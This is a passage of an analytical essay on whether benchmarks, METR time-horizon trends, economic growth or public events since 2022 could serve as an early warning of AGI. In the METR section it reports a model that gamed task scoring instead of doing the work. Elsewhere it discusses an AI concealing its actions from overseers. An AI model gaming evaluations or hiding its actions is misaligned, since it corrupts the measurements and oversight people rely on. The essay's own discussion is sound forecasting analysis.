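The last column also shows that someone can keep postponing the date without being foolish. Anyone who followed the rule would have postponed it every year, by more than a year each time.

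The first row shows that the rule starts out too optimistic. It would have given a 91% chance of AGI by 1966, a bolder forecast than any Simon made in Pittsburgh. Treating every value of θ as equally likely makes very high yearly chances seem plausible at the start, and this still inflates the later figures somewhat. The result also depends on the starting date. If serious attempts began only in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, there are 14 years of failure to count, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years rises to 10/25, or 40%. The rule also gives a year when a few dozen people worked on AI the same weight as a year when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

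Most importantly, the 12% estimate leaves out everything anyone has learned about AI except that AGI hasn't arrived. It is a starting point that a person then updates with current evidence. If she thinks today's AI systems are three times as likely to exist when AGI is less than ten years away as when it isn't, the odds go from 10:71 to 30:71, and the chance rises to about 30%. If she thinks they are equally likely either way, the chance stays at 12%.

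Even 12% is enough to matter. With the illustrative values in the toy formula, a person whose p is 0.12 will act only if she expects more than 82.5% of the others to approve. That makes her unusually sensitive to ridicule, and decades of failed promises have led to plenty of it.

### The sceptics' case today

People still use the record of failed predictions against anyone who expects AGI soon. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that was online in 2026, lists expired predictions with an explanation of why each was wrong. It includes one that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Because the list includes only forecasts that failed, it has the fault that AI Impacts identified.

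In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used history more carefully. They noted that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had hoped ten people could make significant progress in two months. Having built programmable computers, the pioneers felt that AGI was close, and people today make similar claims about whichever step they think comes next. On this view, researchers can see the next obstacle but not the ones after it. Past failures are then evidence about how reliable this kind of reasoning is, and a more disciplined forecaster who reasoned the same way would be no more reliable.

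The pioneers of AI had real results but generalised from them too far, a mistake that a writer in *Fortune* called the "first-step fallacy" in 1982. Simon could point to a program that found proofs of theorems, another that played checkers fairly well, and a computer that designed small electric motors. Some of his colleagues believed that whoever understood great chess would understand thought itself. The usual defence of present claims, that they rest on measured capability while the pioneers relied on hope, is therefore only half right about the pioneers.

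However, Simon had only a handful of programs, each built for one kind of task, and no record of how fast a single system was improving across many kinds of task. Today's forecasters have years of such measurements, on tasks that nobody specifically designed the systems to do. The sceptics are right to ask how much further AI will have to go after its next success, and the failures of the 1960s are a good reason to keep asking. But those failures can't settle the question, because the answer depends on what the new measurements measure.

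## Can benchmarks and trend lines serve as the alarm?

A test score would be a fire alarm if everyone agreed that it meant AGI was a few years away. Researchers have far more scores available than they had in 2017, and forecasters extend the best-known trend line years into the future. Yudkowsky expected that such evidence would not produce agreement, because people can explain each success by saying that the task was easier than it looked.

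### What one success reveals

Machines tend to master the tasks whose difficulty people overestimated first, so early milestones are not a fair sample of the tasks that once looked hard. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, which won at chess with methods that had little use for anything else.

Suppose that before Deep Blue's match an observer gives a 10% chance that researchers have found methods general enough to lead to AGI and, independently, a 50% chance that narrow methods are enough for chess. The program wins if either is true, so the chance of a win is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55. After the win, her estimate for general methods rises to 0.1/0.55, or 18%, and her estimate that narrow methods are enough for chess rises to 0.5/0.55, or 91%. She then reads how Deep Blue works and learns that it uses narrow methods. Because those methods fully explain the win, her estimate for general methods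 returns to 10%.

AlphaGo's design looked more general to Yudkowsky, but the program played only Go. A sceptic could study the same design and decide that Go had been the easy part. Interpreting the evidence required judging how general the method was, and experts had no agreed way to do that.

The selection effect is much weaker when one system passes many tests that people chose in advance. If the observer picks five tests, and each has an independent 50% chance of being passable with a narrow trick, all five will be passable that way only about 3% of the time. A system that passes all five raises her estimate for general methods from 10% to 78%. Yudkowsky's examples were programs built for one game, but companies now test a single model on tasks ranging from law exams to software repair, so his argument is somewhat weaker than it was.

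But the 78% figure is right only if the five tricks are unrelated. Most tests give the system a self-contained problem with an answer that a computer can check. If systems are unusually good at problems of that kind, all five tests may share the same weakness, and passing them all would be little better evidence than passing one. Much of the current disagreement about AI progress is about how far this is true.

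### Etzioni's canaries

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had described a fire alarm for AGI and argued convincingly about how much time it would leave. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought the risk from AGI was low, partly did so in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni* (Englander, 2020), he expected warning signs to appear before AGI, like canaries collapsing in a coal mine, and thought people would then have ample time to prepare. His signs were AI systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas.

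AI had arguably passed the Winograd test, one of his canaries, before he published the list, since it scored 90% in 2019. Few people took that as a sign that AGI was near.

Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but whether they count as "fully" self-driving depends on whether a car must also cope with roads and weather its makers have not prepared it for. Chatbots answer patients' questions about their symptoms, which is only part of a doctor's job. As for formulating learning problems, AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, but they are still weak at choosing what to study. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

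Etzioni deserves credit for naming his signs in advance, but three of the four have turned out to be matters of degree, so people can argue for years about whether they have appeared. His promise of ample time also depends on how long AGI takes to follow the signs, which we can't learn from driverless taxis or medical chatbots.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it puts many tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has six steps:

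1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
3. It has each AI system attempt every task several times.
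4. It fits a curve to the system's success rate against the length of the task.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's 50% time horizon.
6. It plots the horizons of successive systems against their release dates and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

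P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P(t) is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵇ has to be 1/4, so if b is 1 the 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, and the system usually finishes them much faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model whose horizon METR first put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results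 on the rest. The professionals came to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knew the project would often be quicker.

### From twelve hours to a working month

The horizon has grown exponentially, but the measured rate depends on the starting year. METR (2026) found doubling times of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had suggested the horizon might be doubling every four months in 2024.

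Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in May 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in February 2028 if it doubled every 196 days.

The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, starting from each end of that interval and from the central estimate.

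| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| Four months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

The dates in the table run from June 2026 to October 2028, although every row assumes that the trend continues exactly as before. Even the latest date is soon for someone planning alignment research, but someone who wants to be sure before acting could still dispute much of the table.

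Such estimates can go out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the record at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15. Little more than a month later, METR published a figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

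### The top of the scale

All three dates in the table's last column have passed, and METR's measurements can't show whether any system had reached a working month by those dates. METR's January 2026 task set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

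Near this ceiling, small measurement decisions have large effects. When METR enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Progress since 2023 therefore looked faster, although the models were the same. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

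Cheating made a much larger difference. In June 2026 METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes passed a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Depending on how METR scored those attempts, the model's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The highest would mean that AI had passed a horizon of one working month by June, while the lowest would mean that it had not improved since February.

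METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement, as in the test-design exercise, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

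Sayash Kapoor, who had compared today's expectations of AGI with those of the field's founders, welcomed the new kind of test and was not surprised by the weak results. Adding longer tasks extends the range METR can measure for a while, but it will need still longer ones if the trend continues, and timing a single month-long task takes a person a month of work.

### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a benchmark can also rise from near zero to near the maximum too quickly to give much warning. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation chose games that people could solve and AI systems could not. When it launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the highest score among leading AI models was 0.5% by the foundation's revised count.

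Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. The other harness had features that OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with during a game.

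Which result matters depends on what the test is for. People who want to know what a company can build will count the software as part of the system, while those who want to know how well the model itself copes with novelty will object that OpenAI's engineers supplied part of the answer. Either way, progress in six months was enormous. OpenAI declared the test saturated, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* covered the dispute under the headline "AGI has arrived" and quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, who denied that it had.

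Everyone in this dispute could accept the measurements. They disagreed about what solving unfamiliar games implies for other intellectual work, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. The timing of the results is also a problem for anyone hoping for a better test. In March, a score near zero could have meant that AI was six months or twenty years from solving these games, and by September, scores were so high that the test could barely measure further progress.

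### Forecasters and sceptics

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in 2025, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The group's forecasts used METR's horizons, but in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon would let a company replace its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagreed about whether the trend would steepen. The group now preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

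At that point its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses this term for, roughly, a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the forecasters said such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

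The main reason was a report that METR published on 5 November after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

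A result that surprising is a good reason to change a forecast, but also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues admitted they had not worked out why the model was wrong. Their methods now gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

In the same month, Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared METR's chart and the *AI 2027* scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Real tasks were messier than test tasks, and the systems could complete only much shorter ones. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because testers must be able to score them.

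He also says he used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The AI Futures forecasters relied mainly on a report about Anthropic. So the two sides were partly describing different companies, and Anthropic might have been moving faster. They could also both be right about the same company, if AI is improving very quickly at work that a computer can check and slowly at everything else. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of METR's report, notes that the doubled pace applies at least to tasks that people can easily measure.

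Mathematics is the clearest case of checkable work. In late November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a proof written in a language that a computer can check. If other mathematicians confirm this, it will be a far greater feat than winning at chess or Go. Naam could still reply that few jobs come with a program that checks the work.

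People who are very worried about AI also disagree about the dates. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and feared that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

### Four requirements for an alarm

These charts have already changed what some people do. The AI Futures forecasters called for an industry-wide pause after METR's report, and so did Paul Christiano, according to Mowshowitz. Like a real alarm as Grace described it, a chart also gives worried researchers evidence to cite, which makes them less likely to look foolish.

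A fire alarm has to work on people who are not already inclined to worry. For a benchmark or trend line to do that, everyone who needs to act would have to see it, agree on what it meant, and know from it what to do. It would also have to indicate a date early enough to be useful.

METR's chart comes closest to being seen by everyone, because METR publishes both the measurements and the code. The recent acceleration is much less visible. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The evidence against that belief came from Anthropic's unreleased models. METR saw the data on them, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence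 METR had found most informative.

The public therefore has to trust METR for much of it. An alarm can still work this way, since a fire bell gives people no evidence of fire other than its ringing. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about their own progress for months, and that many people believed it only when METR said so. Some readers may have needed a source they trusted more than they needed new facts.

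Trend lines most clearly fail the requirement that people agree on what the measurements mean. Sceptics and forecasters can accept every point on METR's chart and still disagree about whether the skills transfer to ordinary work. Even inside Anthropic, METR found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. The surveys of AI researchers also show no agreement on when AGI will arrive.

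Trend lines are better for predicting dates, but they don't predict when AGI will arrive. They can be used to calculate when the horizon will reach 167 hours, but nobody knows whether a system with that horizon would be an AGI, a very good programmer, or something that still needs a person to tell it what is worth doing. The AI Futures forecasts are for a more relevant event, but if they are right, they give about a year's notice, which is half the shortest warning Yudkowsky had in mind.

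METR's chart doesn't commit anyone to act. A company can commit itself by setting a threshold in advance, as Anthropic did for the pace of its own research. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happened in its AI development, by the time AI had sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, but after reading METR's report in November, Cotra thought they had.

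Benchmark scores can't settle the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of twice the earlier rate lies well inside that interval, and the scores alone don't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

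## Would economic change give the alarm before AGI?

An economy growing several times faster than usual would be much harder to dismiss than a high benchmark score, which people can attribute to an easy test. If AI transforms the economy some years before AGI arrives, the change might persuade people who were not persuaded by charts of AI progress.

### The argument from continuous takeoff

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano explained why he expected this. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that can do everything, someone will build a slightly worse one that can do most things, and it will have nearly as large an effect. Companies will be trying to make AI useful, so they will put each version to work as soon as it is profitable. This view is called continuous takeoff, or sometimes slow takeoff, though the takeoff is slow only compared with a sudden jump.

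Christiano made a testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19%. That is roughly six times the current rate of about 3%, at which output takes 23 years to double. If Christiano is right, people will see growth that fast before the most extreme changes begin. He wrote that "crazy stuff" would already be happening by then and that everyone would probably be "freaking out", which would be close to a fire alarm.

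### Why output might stay on trend

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay online. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

One of his reasons was that regulation and slow adoption hold back most improvements. An AI system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time if the trials and approvals still take years. He thought the same was true of housing, aircraft and medical equipment. He therefore expected output to stay on trend until some system was capable enough to act without anyone's cooperation, when regulators could no longer slow it down. Christiano answered that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and computer chips, and that at least one country would probably allow it.

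Yudkowsky also argued that a technology can have most of the parts it needs and still have almost no effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. An AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would still have reason to behave well, but it might not once it could hide everything. So the last step before a dangerous system could be short, even if the underlying technology progressed smoothly. Christiano thought such jumps happen mainly where few people are investing. He argued that once an industry has spent trillions of dollars on a technology, somebody will already have tried the easy improvements.

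Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Christiano thought world output would very probably grow by 10% in at least one year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, but said his view did not rule it out and that growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of what Christiano had predicted. Yudkowsky could not have won such a bet until the world ended, which was part of the reason they did not agree on terms.

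### How a smooth trend can look sudden

Even if Christiano is right about the technology, economic statistics may give little warning. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into the part driven by AI and everything else, and notes that the AI part can grow quickly for years before it is large enough to matter. In the table's made-up example, AI starts at 0.1% of world output and triples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%.

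| Year | AI's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 6 | 38% | 37% |
| 7 | 64% | 78% |
| 8 | 84% | 129% |

Growth in the third year is still lower than the 5.5% that Christiano found for 2006–2007, so an economist could reasonably call it a good year. Three years later, growth is 37%. This economy narrowly passes Christiano's test, because the first four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. Someone who waited for annual growth of 10% would see it about three years before output first doubled within a year.

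A real AI industry would probably run short of chips, electricity or customers long before it tripled eight times. These shortages would give people more time but also make the early figures even easier to ignore.

### Revenue and adoption in late 2026

The table's starting share is close to the real one. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A month earlier Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both figures are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, or 0.11% of a world output of roughly $120 trillion.

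The assumed growth rate is also plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. It also cites evidence that people value AI chatbots at substantially more than the companies earn from them, so revenue understates the benefit.

Christiano's forecast of AI investment has so far been closer than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano estimated that around $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and expected this to reach trillions, a boom that Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Not all of that is for AI, and it is still short of trillions, but it is a very large increase in five years.

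Christiano underestimated how quickly AI revenue would grow. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, might start at under $10 million a year and double annually, reaching less than $320 million after five doublings. If programming accounts for even 1% of the revenue reported for OpenAI and Anthropic, it already brings in four times that.

Most companies outside the industry have changed much less. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or just drafts letters with it.

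Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives who expect such a small gain are not preparing for AGI, though they may be poor forecasters.

### More code, few more products

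AI has advanced furthest in programming, and even there the gains shrink before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

For example, suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a product, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of the original time, so the same people can release 30% more products. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could release only 56% more, because everything else would take as long as before.

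This supports half of Yudkowsky's argument. Output can lag far behind ability even without a regulator, because testing, design and deciding what to build are enough to delay it. If AI then learned to do the remaining 64% of the work, output could rise very quickly. Christiano would expect AI to take over that work a piece at a time, so that people were adding only a little by the time they left the process. We can't tell from the release figures which of them is right about the last stage.

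A simpler explanation for the lack of extra downloads may be that people have only so much use for new software, however cheaply companies can make it.

### The dispute over young workers

AI may already have had a visible effect on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

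The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment is flat or rising.

Other economists blame remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of roughly 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming statistically indistinguishable from zero.

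The effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring are hard to separate because both affect many of the same jobs. Someone who works all day at a computer can work from home, and a language model can also do much of her work. The timing gives some support to each explanation. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. But the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured was still widening in 2026, long after the move to remote work.

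Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap remains when they control for remote work. But they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They describe the pattern without claiming that AI caused it. The economist Joshua Mask studied new workers separately and found lower earnings in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

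AI probably explains some of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much. For the question of an alarm, the economists' disagreement matters more than which of them is right. They have hundreds of millions of records and still can't agree whether AI caused a change that has already happened, and an ordinary employer or official has much less evidence.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI companies could transform their own research well before they transform anything else. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this would lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no researchers or computing power. Better AI systems help to find more efficient algorithms, which in turn make better AI systems. The acceleration sustains itself if

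a × b × c > 1

where a is the long-run percentage gain in the efficiency of algorithms from 1% more research effort, b is the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more AI capability, and c is the percentage gain in capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient.

Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so a is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and gives a c of about 6.5. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if b is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. From the gains that engineers report, they estimate that each point adds about 9%, which makes the product of a, b and c roughly 0.6.

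They concluded in September 2026 that the acceleration was probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the feedback was getting stronger. They called the estimate very rough, and nearly all the data they would need is private. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace is a reason to redo the calculation, but it doesn't contradict the result, because AI can make research much faster while any further acceleration still depends on buying more chips.

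Yudkowsky compared such a threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. He was right that the difference can be this small, but how sudden the change is depends on how long each generation lasts. At 1.001, a quantity grows about 2.7-fold in a thousand generations. That can take a fraction of a second for neutrons, but it would take 500 years for AI models at six months per generation. Outsiders would notice only if AI research went well past the threshold or its cycles became much shorter.

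The condition also leaves out the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could become superhuman at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but stay mediocre at work for which there is little data. Progress within AI companies would then accelerate while economic output hardly changed.

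Such a burst might not last. If training a model requires two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves, and progress slows until AI can improve the other step too. But outsiders would have trouble telling a temporary burst from the start of something larger, and economic statistics wouldn't help them.

### Whether people would recognise it

Christiano gave up his 2018 expectation that everyone would be freaking out. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that catastrophically risky AI could plausibly exist soon and that there probably would not be a strong consensus about this until the danger was already serious. He added, "There is not necessarily any 'fire alarm.'"

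This is consistent with continuous takeoff. If change is gradual, each year is only somewhat stranger than the last, and people can get used to it without ever having to change their minds. Gradual change can also be fast. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano imagined AI progress with doubling times of 12 months, then 6, then 3. If that pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into two years. In 2022 he expected the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, possibly months.

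COVID-19 had also made him more pessimistic about how people would respond. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge of this size. He expected people to prefer explanations that sounded realistic to ones that sounded like science fiction. Since companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, a boom would not force them to solve it.

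A boom would also be popular. Unlike smoke, which makes people uncomfortable, growth of 10% a year would make many of them richer, and those who lost their jobs would be more concerned about that than about the approach of AGI. Governments might respond with retraining and new taxes, as they would to any other wave of automation. People who think of AI as a normal technology could reconcile even very fast growth with that view by comparing AI to electricity.

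Yudkowsky imagined the final years as "a lot of people looking around nervously and privately wondering" whether he was right, each concluding from the others' silence that he must be mistaken. Economic growth alone wouldn't end this pluralistic ignorance.

Economic change would give the alarm only if it were visible before AGI arrived and people took it as a sign of AGI. Investment and revenue have already grown enormously, which counts against the idea that the economy will show no sign of AGI beforehand. But world output is still growing at its usual rate, and AI research could advance faster than the economy changes. There is much less reason to expect people to agree on what the change means. Growth of 19% a year might well bring agreement, but anyone who waits for it is assuming that AGI will arrive at least four years after the boom begins.

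## Have public events since 2022 worked as an alarm?

Few people follow time horizons or productivity statistics, but several AI events since late 2022 have reached a mass audience. One of them counts as a fire alarm only if the people who needed to act noticed it, felt free to voice concern afterwards, agreed that it meant AGI was near, and changed what they were doing.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It reached 100 million users faster than any web application before it, according to the blog From the New World. Most people had known AlphaGo only from the news, but anyone with a browser could question ChatGPT and judge its answers.

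Public concern rose soon afterwards. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited, and its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports the results. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was about two weeks old, 38% were more concerned than excited, almost the same as a year earlier. By August 2023 the figure was 52%. But GPT-4 and two well-publicised warnings about AI also appeared between those surveys, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT.

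AISafety.info notes that some people thought ChatGPT had some characteristics of a fire alarm because it made the public aware of what AI could do. But it didn't produce agreement that AGI was near. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 brought forward their date for AI that could do every task, but only to 2047.

The first companies to act on ChatGPT sped up their work on AI. Microsoft and Google had both launched rival chatbots by the end of March 2023. The evidence that might have worried them about AI was also evidence that they could make money from it.

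### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter eventually received more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell and Musk. No leading company announced a pause in response. In July, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

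Public disapproval can't explain this. YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 American adults in early April, and 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Many of them had probably never thought about the idea before, so the figure is weak evidence of how strongly they felt. Still, a company that paused would have had little reason to expect public ridicule.

Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* magazine that month, he wrote that many AI researchers expected a catastrophe, and that more of them dared to say so in private than in public. This fits his account of 2017, except that he now said they carried on because they thought others would continue even if they quit. He also took a little hope from reports that people outside the industry, when they first heard of the danger, concluded that nobody should build AGI.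 He did not say whether his 2017 forecast had failed, but both remarks complicate it, since the researchers he described had an obstacle besides embarrassment and the outsiders apparently needed no alarm.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If researchers in 2017 lacked social permission to talk about extinction, they had much more of it after this statement. YouGov, which had been tracking the question for six years, found that the share of people in Britain who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 percentage points in 2023 (*There has been a 10pt increase*, 2023).

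The sentence included no date or policy, which probably helped it attract such varied signatures. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 could sign it, and so could someone who opposed every law proposed so far. The sentence therefore made worry about AI respectable without showing that the signatories thought AGI was near.

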